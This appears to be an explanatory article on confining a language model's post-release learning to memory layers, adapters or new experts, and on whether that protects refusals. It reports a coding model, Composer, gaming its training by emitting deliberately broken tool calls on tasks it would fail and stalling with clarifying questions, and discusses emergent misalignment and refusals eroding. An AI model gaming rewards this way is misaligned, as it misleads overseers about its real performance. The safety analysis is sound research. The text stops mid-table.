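# Confining a language model's learning after release to memory layers, adapters and sparse parameters

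## Learning after release, forgetting and safety training

A large language model's knowledge and behavior are both stored in its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that set how strongly one unit of its neural network acts on another. Developers normally fix these numbers before they release the model. Confinement lets a model keep learning after release while limiting which parameters can change. The developer freezes most or all of the released model's weights and restricts later learning to a small chosen subset of them or to parameters added for the purpose. Researchers developed confinement mainly to stop models from losing old abilities. Fewer experiments have tested whether it also protects a model's refusals and values.

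### How a released model comes about

In pretraining, the developer trains the network on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the weights so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model will continue a scam email as readily as a chemistry lecture. Safety training follows, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training adjusts the weights to favour the answers they prefer. Refusal, the trained behaviour of declining harmful requests, comes largely from this stage. The developer then freezes the weights, so a user who praises an answer in a chat changes none of them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. A chatbot that seems to remember its user is looking up notes in a separate database.

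Fine-tuning reopens the weights. The developer, or a customer, takes the released model and goes on training it on new and usually narrower data. At each step the training program measures the model's error L on a batch of new examples, works out for every weight which way to move it to shrink that error, and moves it a little:

new W = old W − η × (gradient of L)

where η is a small step size. Nothing in L refers to the old abilities. A weight that helped with French verbs, or with declining a request for malware, will move if the new batch gets easier that way. For safety training the implication is uncomfortable, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) states it bluntly: the training that made the model refuse lives in the same weights as everything else, with no firewall between the two, so a model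 that can forget a skill can forget its safety training. This is an argument from how networks store things, with no experiment attached, and work on particular layers and experts complicates it.

### Measuring what a model forgets

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. It matters when the network must still do its old tasks. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied a case at Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over five years and the prediction models had to learn each new one without getting worse on those still running. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. Replay, the obvious remedy, mixes stored examples of earlier behaviour into later training, but the machines produce too much sensor data to keep it all.

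Researchers measure forgetting by scoring the model on held-out questions (ones that never appear in training), training it on something else, and scoring it again. If the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before and 20 after, its score has dropped by 60 points, or by 75% of the original score. Papers report the drop both ways, so it is easy to compare their figures incorrectly.

When a model learns several tasks in sequence, a common summary is its mean success rate across all the tasks after training on the last one. *t-DGR* (2024), a method for systems that learn to act from examples, uses this measure. The mean can hide a low score on one task, since final scores of 30, 90 and 90 average 70, as do 70, 70 and 70. If refusing harmful requests were one of the tasks, gains on the others could hide its collapse. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving software that receives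 a series of weight updates, is stricter. It compares every update with the starting model, counts the individual cases that got worse, reports the worst stage, and repeats the training with another random seed to separate the effect of task order from noise. The safety equivalent would be a count of the requests that a model used to decline and now answers.

The timing of tests also matters. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested image classifiers as often as after every update and found sharp drops in performance just after the task changed. A test at the end of training would miss any drop the model had recovered from, even though a deployed model would have been serving people during the drop.

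### Three places to put new learning

A memory layer holds a large table of slots, each a trained pair of a key and a value. For each token, the layer computes a query, compares it with the keys, keeps the few best matches and returns a weighted mix of their values. If slots 12 and 40 match with weights 0.7 and 0.3, the layer returns 0.7·v₁₂ + 0.3·v₄₀ and does not use the rest of the table, perhaps a million slots. Training can then change only v₁₂ and v₄₀, and text that never reads those slots produces exactly the same output as before. Google's Titans architecture works on a related principle but has no table of slots. According to Transformer, a small memory module updates its own weights when something surprising arrives, while the core model stays frozen.

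An adapter leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds a small trained correction beside it. In the usual form, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the layer computes

output = Wx + BAx

where x is the list of numbers coming in. A squeezes x down to r numbers and B spreads those r numbers back out to full size; r is the rank. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while a rank-2 adapter holds 2,000 in A and 2,000 in B. A rank-1 case is small enough to do by hand. Let A be the row (1, 0, 0) and B the column (0, 0, −2). For x = (3, 5, 7), Ax is 3, and BAx is (0, 0, −6). Whatever x comes in, this adapter can only push the third output number up or down, by an amount that depends on the first input number. It has one direction to work with. A rank-2 adapter has two independent directions and any mixture of them, and so on upwards. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook: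 cheap, about as much memory each as a short phone video, and hopeless for turning the cookbook into a motorcycle manual.

The remaining design adds an expert to a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each token therefore uses only a small part of the model. Composer 2.5, a coding model described in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters per token, about 3%. To teach such a model something new, a developer can freeze the existing experts, add another, and train only that expert and the router's rule for choosing it. Tokens that the router does not send to the new expert pass through the old ones as before. The router is the weak point, since it will send the new expert tokens that the old ones used to handle if it scores that expert too highly.

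### Few parameters, many behaviours

These designs can greatly reduce forgetting. Sparse memory fine-tuning trains only the memory slots that the model reads heavily on a new batch but rarely on background text. In the experiment that introduced it, a held-out score fell by 11%, compared with 71% with an adapter and 89% with ordinary fine-tuning. However, leaving the rest of the model unchanged does not guarantee that the rest of its behaviour is safe.

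That conflates two properties. A change has parameter locality if it touches few parameters, and behavioural locality if it alters what the model does on few kinds of input. A change can have parameter locality without behavioural locality because the model computes every output from the frozen weights and the new parameters together. In the rank-1 adapter example, suppose that Wx = (1, 2, 5) for some harmful request, and that the layers above decline whenever the third number is greater than 4. The released model declines. With the adapter attached, the sum is (1, 2, −1) and the model complies, even though W is unchanged. The adapter also shifts the sum in the same direction on every input whose first number is positive, whatever that input is about. The same applies to a value read from a memory slot or the output of an added expert, because later frozen layers process it along with the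 rest of their input.

In real networks, a small edit to the weights can have a large effect. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports an experiment at MIT in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra was searching for an edit that would improve the model, which ordinary training on new documents does not do, so the result gives some idea of what a tiny change can do but little idea of what it usually does. Narrow training data can also have wide effects. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data leads to broad misbehaviour. In another case, rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational style made a model mention goblins more often.

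One certain benefit of confinement is that the new learning can be undone. If the core weights never changed, the developer can recover the released model by detaching the adapter or restoring the old memory table, though this loses everything learned since. With ordinary fine-tuning, the developer can do this only if someone kept a copy of the old weights, and there is no clean way to tell what the new training changed.

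### What could stay intact

"Alignment" covers several tendencies, and a model can keep one while losing another. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) divides a system's behaviour into capabilities, what it can do, and propensities, what it tends to do. Propensities include refusal patterns, honesty, conversational style and decision-making dispositions. The paper treats single stored facts, such as a customer's billing record, as separate from both. A disposition shows across many situations and a fact in only a few, so a method that contains facts well may still do badly at containing a change of disposition.

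Refusals are the easiest part to test. The tester sends a fixed set of harmful requests before and after the update and counts how many the model answers, then does the same with harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that declines everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Honesty is harder to test. A tester can ask a factual question neutrally, ask it again with pressure or an incentive to answer falsely, and check whether the answer changes. Testers usually measure bias with pairs of prompts that differ only in a name or a group, or with questions whose text gives no reason to pick one person over another. Broader values are the hardest to test. Testers give the model open questions and invented dilemmas and have people or another model grade the replies, so the result depends on the grader and the choice of dilemmas.

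A model can also become more dangerous while its refusal rate stays the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from security researchers and becomes better at exploiting software without anyone intending it. It might refuse as often as before, but each failure to refuse would be more dangerous. In another of its scenarios, the assistant learns that people who object to a refusal usually turn out to be legitimate, and it gradually becomes more willing to comply, with no attacker involved. Both scenarios are hypothetical but plausible.

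### How much learning in the weights is in use

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort continual learning into three levels by what changes. At CL1 the system adapts to the text in its context window, and the adaptation ends with the session. At CL2 it writes to an external store, such as a chatbot's memory or a set of files, and reads it back later. At CL3 its own parameters change in response to experience. They leave out one-off fine-tuning and new versions from the developer, because neither adapts continuously. Confined learning from live use would be CL3. Most experiments with memory layers and adapters train in stages that a researcher chose, so strictly they fall outside the definition. Pacchiardi and colleagues still use one-off training as evidence of what CL3 could do.

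CL1 and CL2 are very common. CL3 is rare, and the best-documented case does not confine learning to part of the model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the five-hour cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*: collect billions of tokens of interaction with the current model, turn the reactions into rewards, adjust "all the model weights", run the tests, and release. In live comparisons on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

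An earlier Cursor model, Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of its reward, which is 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%. How readily the model offers suggestions is a minor disposition, and live feedback trains it directly into the weights. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

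Others are moving in the same direction more slowly. MediaPost reports that Trajectory, a start-up that sells continual learning to companies, retrains models weekly and aims to update them hourly or at every interaction. According to Inc. Russia, Trajectory has since opened its platform to the public, and its founders insist on keeping people in control of the training.

There is no public sign that the large general-purpose models keep learning after release. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not reached them, and that outsiders know little about how often a served model changes. Ten months later the new flagships still came as separate numbered versions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has a knowledge cutoff of June, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a secondary roundup. Adapters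 are in commercial use, and Google lets customers tune Gemini with them, but as a one-off job. Opinions differ on whether the labs need more than that. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* rejects the case that a long enough context window could hold six months of work experience. It argues that a store that grows with every user does not scale, and that what a model learns in use is lost unless it gets back into the weights.

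### Testing a system that keeps changing

Safety tests run before release describe the model people use only if it does not change afterward. Pacchiardi and colleagues write the system's state after turn t of session s as z, which includes its memories and weights, and its output to an input x as a draw from p(· | z, x). In a frozen system z is fixed, so one round of tests covers every user. Once z depends on experience, copies of the same release diverge, and the object of evaluation becomes the trajectory of the system's capabilities and propensities over time.

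One proposal is to put a system through long simulated use in sandboxes, by both ordinary users and attackers, while evaluators pause its learning at intervals and run the usual tests. Records of how the system changed would then be used to train monitors that forecast how a deployed copy will change. Testing after every update would be simpler, but the proponents consider it infeasible for systems that change often and separately for each user.

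Cursor's practice suggests that the second condition matters more than the first. Composer changes several times a day, but everyone gets the same model, so the company can test each version before release, and does. The only test Jackson and colleagues name is CursorBench, which covers software engineering, but the misbehaviour they report was not a failure of coding skill. Composer learned to emit a deliberately broken tool call on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training pipeline discarded those examples and so never penalised them. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the share of replies that contained an edit began to fall. The team caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. A gradual shift in behaviour is easy to miss when testers compare each version only with the one before it, which is a reason to track behaviour across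 the whole series of updates.

The proposal is a position paper without experiments, and Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail. Tiny differences in early experience could grow until forecasting fails, as with the weather. A system could also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the sandbox might reach only the harmless ones. No number of good runs can rule out either problem, though a single bad run is enough to prove it exists. They suggest that developers limit how much experience a system accumulates before someone checks it, and build in circuit-breakers that pause learning or roll it back. Confinement makes rolling back easier, since developers only have to restore an adapter, a table or an expert.

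## Sparse memory fine-tuning: updating a few slots in a memory layer

Restoring an old table undoes new learning only if all of that learning went into the table. Sparse memory fine-tuning further limits each update to between 500 and 10,000 slots in a table of about a million. A team at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley introduced the method in October 2025, and a group at the University of Michigan rebuilt it twice in 2026. Their experiments measure whether a model keeps its facts and skills, but not refusals. The rule for choosing slots is simple enough that one can work out by hand which slots it would protect.

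### From product keys to memory layers

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, alternates attention layers, which pass information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A feed-forward layer uses all its weights on every token, so a bigger layer needs more computation per token. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues replaced one or more feed-forward layers with a memory, a trained table from which each token reads only a few entries, so the table can grow to a billion parameters with almost no extra computation. They trained on 28 billion words of news and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A 12-layer model with one memory reached 13.7, against 14.0 for a 24-layer model without one, and ran twice as fast.

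A large table is hard to search because comparing a query with a million keys for every token would take more computation than the feed-forward layer did. Product keys avoid this by splitting each key in half. The memory layer stores 1,024 first halves and 1,024 second halves, and every pairing counts as a key, which gives 1,048,576 keys from 2,048 stored pieces. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) describes the arrangement as a grid with sides of length n, in which row i and column j point to slot n × i + j, so row 3, column 7 of a 1,024-wide grid is slot 3,079. The search scores the rows and columns separately and combines only the best of each. It finds exactly the same keys as a full search with roughly a thousandth of the computation.

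Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, scaled the idea up to base models of 134 million to 8 billion parameters, with three memory layers sharing a table of up to 128 billion. The gains were largest on factual questions. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a model with 1.3 billion ordinary parameters scored 32.6 without a memory and 62.1 with 64 million slots. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on twice as much text scored 64.0. Skills such as coding improved less. At 8 billion parameters, scores rose by about two points on one coding test and fell by two on another. Replacing more than three feed-forward layers also lowered performance, so the table can supplement the ordinary layers but not replace them entirely. The paper ends with the hope that sparse updates might allow "less forgetting, fewer hallucinations, and continual learning", but its experiments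 did not test this.

### One lookup, step by step

For each token, the layer receives a list of numbers x from the layer below. With K for the table of keys and V for the table of values, it computes:

q = query projection of x

I = the k slots whose keys score highest against q

s = softmax of those k scores

y = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + s_k v_k

output = (y ⊙ silu(xW₁))W₂

Suppose a memory layer has 16 slots arranged in four rows and four columns, all numbered from zero, and k = 2. The first half of the query scores the rows 0.1, 2.0, 0.4 and 1.5, and the second half scores the columns 1.0, 0.2, 0.8 and −0.5. The highest-scoring rows are 1 and 3, and the highest-scoring columns are 0 and 2. Adding the scores gives 3.0 for row 1, column 0 and 2.8 for row 1, column 2. The other two pairings score lower, so the layer reads slots 4 and 6. Softmax turns their scores into positive weights that add up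 to 1, here 0.55 and 0.45, and the layer returns 0.55·v₄ + 0.45·v₆.

The last line is the gate. W₁ projects x to one number for each position in y, and silu, a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, turns each number into a multiplier. These multipliers scale y position by position (⊙), and W₂ projects the result back to the width the rest of the model uses. The same stored value can therefore have a strong effect in one context and almost none in another. Several heads, each with its own query and keys, run this search in parallel on the same values.

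Sparse memory fine-tuning trains only the values. The keys, the query projection, the gate and all other layers stay frozen. If the model has a single memory layer, a given text reads the same slots after training as before, because nothing below that layer changes. With several memory layers, a changed value in the lowest one changes the queries in the memory layers above it, so a text can begin to read slots it did not read before.

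### Choosing the slots to train

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, still got catastrophic forgetting when they trained every slot that a new batch reads. They attribute this to slots that do general work, such as helping to predict syntax, since training those slots damages everything else that relies on them. They therefore wanted to train only the slots specific to the new material.

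Search engines face the same problem with words. The word "the" appears often in any document and tells the engine nothing about its subject, while "enzyme" appears rarely elsewhere and tells it a lot. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, rewards words that are frequent in one document and rare across the collection. Lin and colleagues put slots in the place of words. Before any fine-tuning, they ran 1,000 random batches of DCLM, a large corpus of web text for pretraining, through the model and recorded which slots each batch read. For a new batch, the score of slot i is

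score(i) = (c(i) / C) × ln((B + 1) / (b(i) + 1))

where c(i) is the number of times the new batch reads slot i, C is the total number of reads in the batch, B is the number of background batches, here 1,000, and b(i) is the number of those in which slot i appears at least once.

In the fact-learning experiment, a batch holds 64 sequences of 64 tokens, and each token makes 32 reads in each of 4 heads, which comes to 524,288 reads when there is no padding. Suppose the batch reads one slot 600 times and that slot appears in 900 of the background batches. Its score is (600 / 524,288) × ln(1,001 / 901), or about 0.00012. Another slot gets only 300 reads but appears in 4 background batches, so its score is (300 / 524,288) × ln(1,001 / 5), or about 0.003, which is about 25 times higher.

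Training then updates only the t slots with the highest scores and blocks the gradient to all the others. Every slot that the batch reads still contributes to the model's output, so the new values have to work with the old ones. The background counts never change, and the developer can store them with the model. The developer doesn't have to mark where one task ends and another begins, because training ranks the slots again for every batch.

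### Learning facts and documents

Lin and colleagues used a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 22 layers. In the memory version, a table of one million slots, each with a value of 1,024 numbers, replaced the feed-forward layer in layer 12. According to Jessy Lin's post *continual learning problem*, the team pretrained this architecture on DCLM, so the model learned from the start how to spread its knowledge over the table. The comparison models had no memory and were pretrained on the same data.

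The first task was to learn 1,000 facts one at a time, such as the name of the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* (Vienna). The team turned each TriviaQA question into a statement and filled a batch with paraphrases of it. This setting is difficult for ordinary fine-tuning because the data are limited and narrow, and each step updates the whole network to fit one statement. Sparse memory fine-tuning updated 500 slots per batch, 0.05% of the table.

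To measure forgetting, the team tested the models on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions, and scored them by F1, which gives credit for overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one. For a similar amount learned, this score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with an adapter and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. These percentages are relative to a low starting score. The ordinary model scored about 0.14 when training had hardly changed it, so an 89% fall leaves a score near 0.015 and a 71% fall leaves one near 0.04. The differences are still large, but they come from a small model that answered few of these questions well before training.

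For the second task, the team trained the models on the Wikipedia pages behind 100 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. They cut the pages into 1,824 chunks and filled each batch with rewritten versions of a single chunk. Because a chunk holds more information than a single fact, they raised t to 10,000. Full fine-tuning and adapters did much better with this more varied material and matched the memory model on the questions, but they still forgot more.

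Because the choice of settings could favour one method, Lin and colleagues repeated the fact task with different learning rates for full fine-tuning, ranks from 32 to 256 for adapters, and 25 to 1,000 trained slots for the memory model. With most methods, models that learned more also forgot more. At any given level of learning, the memory model forgot less than the others.

### The optimiser matters

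In the main comparison, Lin and colleagues used AdamW, the usual choice for language models, for adapters and full fine-tuning. For the memory model they used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight only in proportion to its current gradient. They had first used AdamW for every method, and the memory model already forgot less than the others. Switching it to SGD reduced its forgetting further.

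They attribute this to features of AdamW such as momentum, weight decay and a separate step size for each weight, but do not establish which one is responsible. With momentum, for example, AdamW moves each weight along a running average of recent gradients, so a slot that training selected a moment ago can keep changing even after the rule drops it and blocks its gradient. Anyone relying on a frozen slot for safety would have to check that its stored numbers haven't changed.

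Training the other methods with SGD reduces their forgetting but does not eliminate it. The best adapter run with SGD reached 0.58 on the new facts, up from 0.36, while its NaturalQuestions score fell from 0.14 to 0.09, a loss of about 36%. Full fine-tuning with SGD reached 0.65 on the new facts, but its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.01. With AdamW, both methods scored above 0.7 on the new facts but forgot far more. An adapter can therefore forget about half as much as the 71% figure suggests, but it also learns less.

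### What the background text protects

Lin and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When they ranked slots by raw read counts, without the background term, the model learned about as much with 500 slots but forgot more. With 50 slots the difference in forgetting widened and the model also learned less, so choosing the right slots matters more when fewer are updated. Fine-tuning the memory model in full was far worse than either ranking method. Its final loss on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 3.87, compared with about 1.5 for models that had barely changed.

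The experiment most relevant to safety replaced the background text, DCLM, with the TriviaQA questions that the model was about to learn. The model learned slightly less well and forgot much more, because the counts no longer marked the slots it uses for other kinds of text. NaturalQuestions, the test the researchers used to measure forgetting, worked about as well as DCLM when used as background text. On web text, the model evidently reads most of the slots it needs for factual questions, so web text can stand in for those questions. The method protects the slots that the model reads often on the background text, and it can protect others only by chance.

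Another analysis measured how many slots need training for the model to learn a fact. For each fact, the team collected the slots that the model reads both for every paraphrase and for the question, because training can help with the question only by changing slots that the question uses. These sets typically held 100 to 500 slots, and training far fewer was often enough for the model to answer the question. The question about the cat shared 169 slots with its paraphrases, and training 25 of them was enough. A question about the first American-born winner of golf's British Open needed 100 of 193. The slots that TF-IDF picked tended to overlap with these shared slots, often where a name began or ended, although TF-IDF picked them without using the question.

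### Adding a memory to a finished chat model

Few developers will pretrain a new model just to get a memory layer. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) instead replaced three feed-forward layers of a finished chat model, the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with new memory layers. This discarded what the old layers had learned, so they first trained the memories on general assistant conversations until the model wrote coherently again. With sparse updates, the model then learned new facts within a few hundred steps, while a fully fine-tuned model learned little in that time and got worse at maths. The paper shows that a retrofit can work but gives little idea of how well, because it reports its results only as charts and has no adapter baseline. It also gives the number of examples used to restore the model as 20,000 in one place and 10,000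 in another.

The same four researchers ran a better-controlled comparison soon afterwards. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model on 60,000 four-option medical exam questions from MedMCQA. They checked for forgetting with perplexity on Wikipedia text and with TriviaQA. One design replaced the feed-forward layer with the memory, as before. The other, which they call additive, kept the feed-forward layer and added to it the memory's output, multiplied by a small scale factor.

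They also compared two rules for choosing slots. One was TF-IDF. The other was based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

score(i) = p(i) × ln(p(i) / p₀(i))

where p(i) is slot i's share of the reads in the new batch and p₀(i) its share of all background reads. The two rules count background use differently. Imagine one slot that each of 2,000 background batches reads once, and another that a single batch reads 2,000 times. TF-IDF gives the widely used slot a score of zero and treats the other as almost unused, whereas the KL rule treats them alike.

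| Method | Medical questions (accuracy) | Wikipedia text (perplexity, lower is better) | TriviaQA (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Memory replaces layers, KL | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| Memory added, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| Memory added, KL | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Memory added, trainable scale, KL | 37.8% | 13.1 | 22.3% |
| Adapter (LoRA, rank 16) | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
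| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Sparse updates again forget least, but here they also learn least. The original TF-IDF rule, in the plain additive design, preserved everything but gained only 0.2 points, and low forgetting means little when a model has learned almost nothing. With the KL rule, the gain was 2.5 points, about half of the adapter's 4.6. Letting training adjust the scale factor raised the gain to 3.4 points, but the TriviaQA score then fell by 3.3 points, roughly half of the adapter's loss. The memory model's advantage in forgetting shrinks as its gain approaches the adapter's.

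Gupta and colleagues tried only one learning rate for each method and one adapter rank, so it is hard to tell how much advantage would remain if the methods had learned the same amount. An adapter with gentler settings might have gained 2.5 points with much less damage. They also used AdamW for every method, so slots outside the current selection may have kept changing. The limits they list include testing only one small model and one subject, and having no test that separates the effect of the sparse updates from that of the earlier training that fitted the memory to the model.

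Replacing the original layers did worst among the memory designs, lowering TriviaQA by five to eight points for a gain of about one. Gupta and colleagues attribute the same conclusion to Lin's team, but Lin's team pretrained their model with its memory, so they had no finished layers to replace. That difference probably explains much of the gap between the 2025 result and the 2026 ones. Pretraining organises a memory table's contents over a vast amount of text, while a retrofitted table was trained on 50,000 chat replies. How a memory picks its slots may matter too. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) studies an N-gram memory, in which short runs of tokens determine the slot directly, with no learned query.

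### Which slots hold a refusal?

Lin's model was only pretrained, so it had no trained refusals to lose. The Qwen model was a chat model and could have lost some, but neither Michigan paper tested it with harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues warn that instruction following, code and multi-step reasoning may degrade differently from what they measured. No published study appears to have measured refusals after sparse memory fine-tuning. The argument below is an untested inference from the scoring formula.

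Suppose safety training leaves a memory-layer model with some slots that help it recognise and decline requests for malware. Ordinary web text contains few such requests, and fewer still followed by a refusal, so one of these slots might appear in 2 of the 1,000 background batches. If the model later learns from security documentation and a batch reads that slot 200 times, the slot's score is (200 / 524,288) × ln(1,001 / 3), or about 0.0022. This is 18 times the score of the general-purpose slot in the earlier example, so the rule strongly favours training the refusal slot. The formula counts only how often text reads a slot, so it doesn't distinguish between a slot that holds an obscure fact and one that holds part of a refusal.

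The natural remedy is to add refusals to the background text, but the logarithm limits how much this helps. If the slot appeared in 100 of the 1,000 background batches, its score would fall only to about 0.0009, still seven times that of the general-purpose slot. It would have to appear in about 730 batches for the two scores to match. TF-IDF protects slots that nearly all text uses, and a model refuses only occasionally. The KL rule would do somewhat better for a slot that a few background batches read very heavily, but it too can protect refusals only if the background includes them.

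A developer could instead ban training on any slot that the model reads when it processes a test set of harmful requests. Lin and colleagues suggest a milder approach for factual questions, which gives extra weight to a slot that any question in the protected set uses. A ban would also cover many of the slots the model needs for learning about security, because a request for help with an attack shares most of its vocabulary with a manual on defending against one.

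The inference rests on some assumptions that may not hold. Safety training usually adjusts all the weights, and Lin's design has one memory layer among 22, so most of what makes a model refuse may sit in the frozen core. Memory layers helped most with facts, and it is unclear whether they can store a disposition. The slots that help produce the stock phrases of a refusal, such as an apology, are probably used throughout web text, which would protect them from updates. Training also changes only slots that the model reads while processing the new batch, and a fact about a sitcom cat is unlikely to involve a slot that responds to malware. The risk is greatest when the model learns about subjects close to those it refuses, such as security, medicine or chemistry, where a developer would least want refusals to weaken.

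Keeping the background counts fixed also leaves new learning open to being overwritten. By design, anything the model learns after release goes into slots that the pretraining text rarely reads. The counts still list those slots as rare afterwards, so a later batch that reads them can overwrite them, whether they hold a new fact or a refusal that the developer added to fix a problem. Harmful writes are equally unprotected, but they stay until a later batch happens to read the same slots. Recomputing the counts after each round of learning would help, provided the developer chose text that exercised the new behaviour.

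Lin's post objects to replay partly because modern models go through several rounds of training, so a developer must mix different kinds of old data to keep both the pretraining knowledge and the instruction following. Choosing the background text raises a similar problem. The developer does not have to train on the old data again, but must still decide which text represents everything worth keeping.

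Memory layers allow one check that adapters and full fine-tuning do not. The developer can log every slot that the model reads while processing a harmful request and its old refusal, then compare the log with the list of changed slots. If no slot appears in both, and the model has a single memory layer and always picks its most likely next token, it will give the same refusal word for word, and no one needs to rerun the test. It is unclear how many requests would pass this check. An exchange of 100 tokens makes 12,800 reads in Lin's model, so if reads were random, about six would hit a changed slot after even one update of 500 slots. Reads are not random, and the selection rule avoids popular slots, so the true number could be much lower, or much higher for a request on the same subject as the new material. The document experiment made up to 18 million slot updates in a table of a million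 slots, and after that much training few exchanges would be likely to avoid every changed slot. The developer could still use the log to decide which requests to test first.

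## An N-gram memory table compared with adapters over seven tasks

The slots a memory layer reads depend on the model's activations, so a developer has to run the model and log which slots a harmful request reads. An N-gram memory is a large table in which each short run of N consecutive tokens (an N-gram) points to fixed rows, so the rows it reads depend only on the text. Two open-weight models of 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, have such a table built in. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Hao Wu, Illinois Institute of Technology, October 2026) uses the Qwen model to compare learning in the table with learning in adapters.

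### A table looked up by runs of tokens

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe the version developed at DeepSeek, which they call Engram. At each token the layer takes the two-token and three-token runs that end there. If each word is one token, then at "Wales" in "Princess of Wales" these are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales". A hash function, a fixed formula that turns any run into a row number, says where to look. Two unrelated runs can land on the same row, so the layer uses several hash functions, each with its own table, and joins the rows into one long list of numbers. Two trained matrices turn this list into a key and a value, and the layer computes

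gate = σ(h · key / √d)

output = gate × value

where h is the token's current activation, d is its length as a list of numbers, and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The layer rescales h and the key to a standard size before multiplying them. The output then joins the model's main stream of activations.

Here the activations affect how much the retrieved rows count but not which rows the model reads, so training another part of the model cannot change which rows it reads for a given text. A server can also work out the row numbers before the model runs, so it can keep the table in cheap ordinary memory and fetch the rows in time, which was much of the design's appeal.

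The table holds a large share of what the model knows. When Cheng and colleagues switched it off in a 27-billion-parameter model, the model kept 29–44% of its performance on factual questions but 81–93% on reading comprehension. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the tables of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to zero lowered its accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and works, by 36.8 points from about 52%. Training such a table after release therefore changes a component the model already depends on.

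### Seven languages and three places to write

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a 48-layer mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters outside its N-gram memory table, of which about 6 billion are active per token. According to the Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the table adds another 51 billion parameters, and the model reads it at the second layer. The model reads 16 of the table's 320 million rows for each token.

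Wu taught the model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another: Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic. The model receives a dictionary form and a list of grammatical features and must write the inflected word, as in "go" plus past tense gives "went". Most of this was new to the model, and an answer is either exactly right or wrong. Each language had 5,000 training examples and 125 training steps, with the same data order and optimiser settings for all three update routes:

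- **Memory table only.** Training changes the rows that the current language's training text reads. Everything else stays frozen.
- **One shared adapter.** A single rank-16 adapter, covering attention and every expert, goes on training from one language to the next.
- **Merged adapters.** Each language gets a fresh rank-16 adapter, which Wu then adds permanently to the weights.

The merged route does not confine learning, since it rewrites the core weights seven times. The memory route is less selective than sparse memory fine-tuning, because it trains every row accessed by the training text, with no filter to protect rows that background text needs. It changed between 51,018 and 149,809 rows per language, and 0.21% of the table over the whole chain. The adapter has 2.79 billion parameters, about 80 million of them on any one token's path, so the routes differed greatly in capacity despite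 having equal data.

### How far the activations moved

Wu's measure of change is representation drift. Let h be the activation that enters the output head, the last matrix in the model, which turns h into one score per possible next token. Wu ran fixed prompts through the model before and after training and computed

drift = √( sum of |h_after − h_before|² / sum of |h_before|² )

over all the prompts, taking h at the last token of each. If there were one prompt and h went from (3, 4), which has length 5, to (3, 5), the drift would be 1/5, or 20%.

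Generic drift compares the updated model with the released one on 128 maths problems and 64 programming problems. Old-task drift compares the final model with the model just after it learned each language, on 64 held-out questions from that language.

| Where the learning went | Maths drift, first task | Maths drift, last task | Code drift, first task | Code drift, last task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
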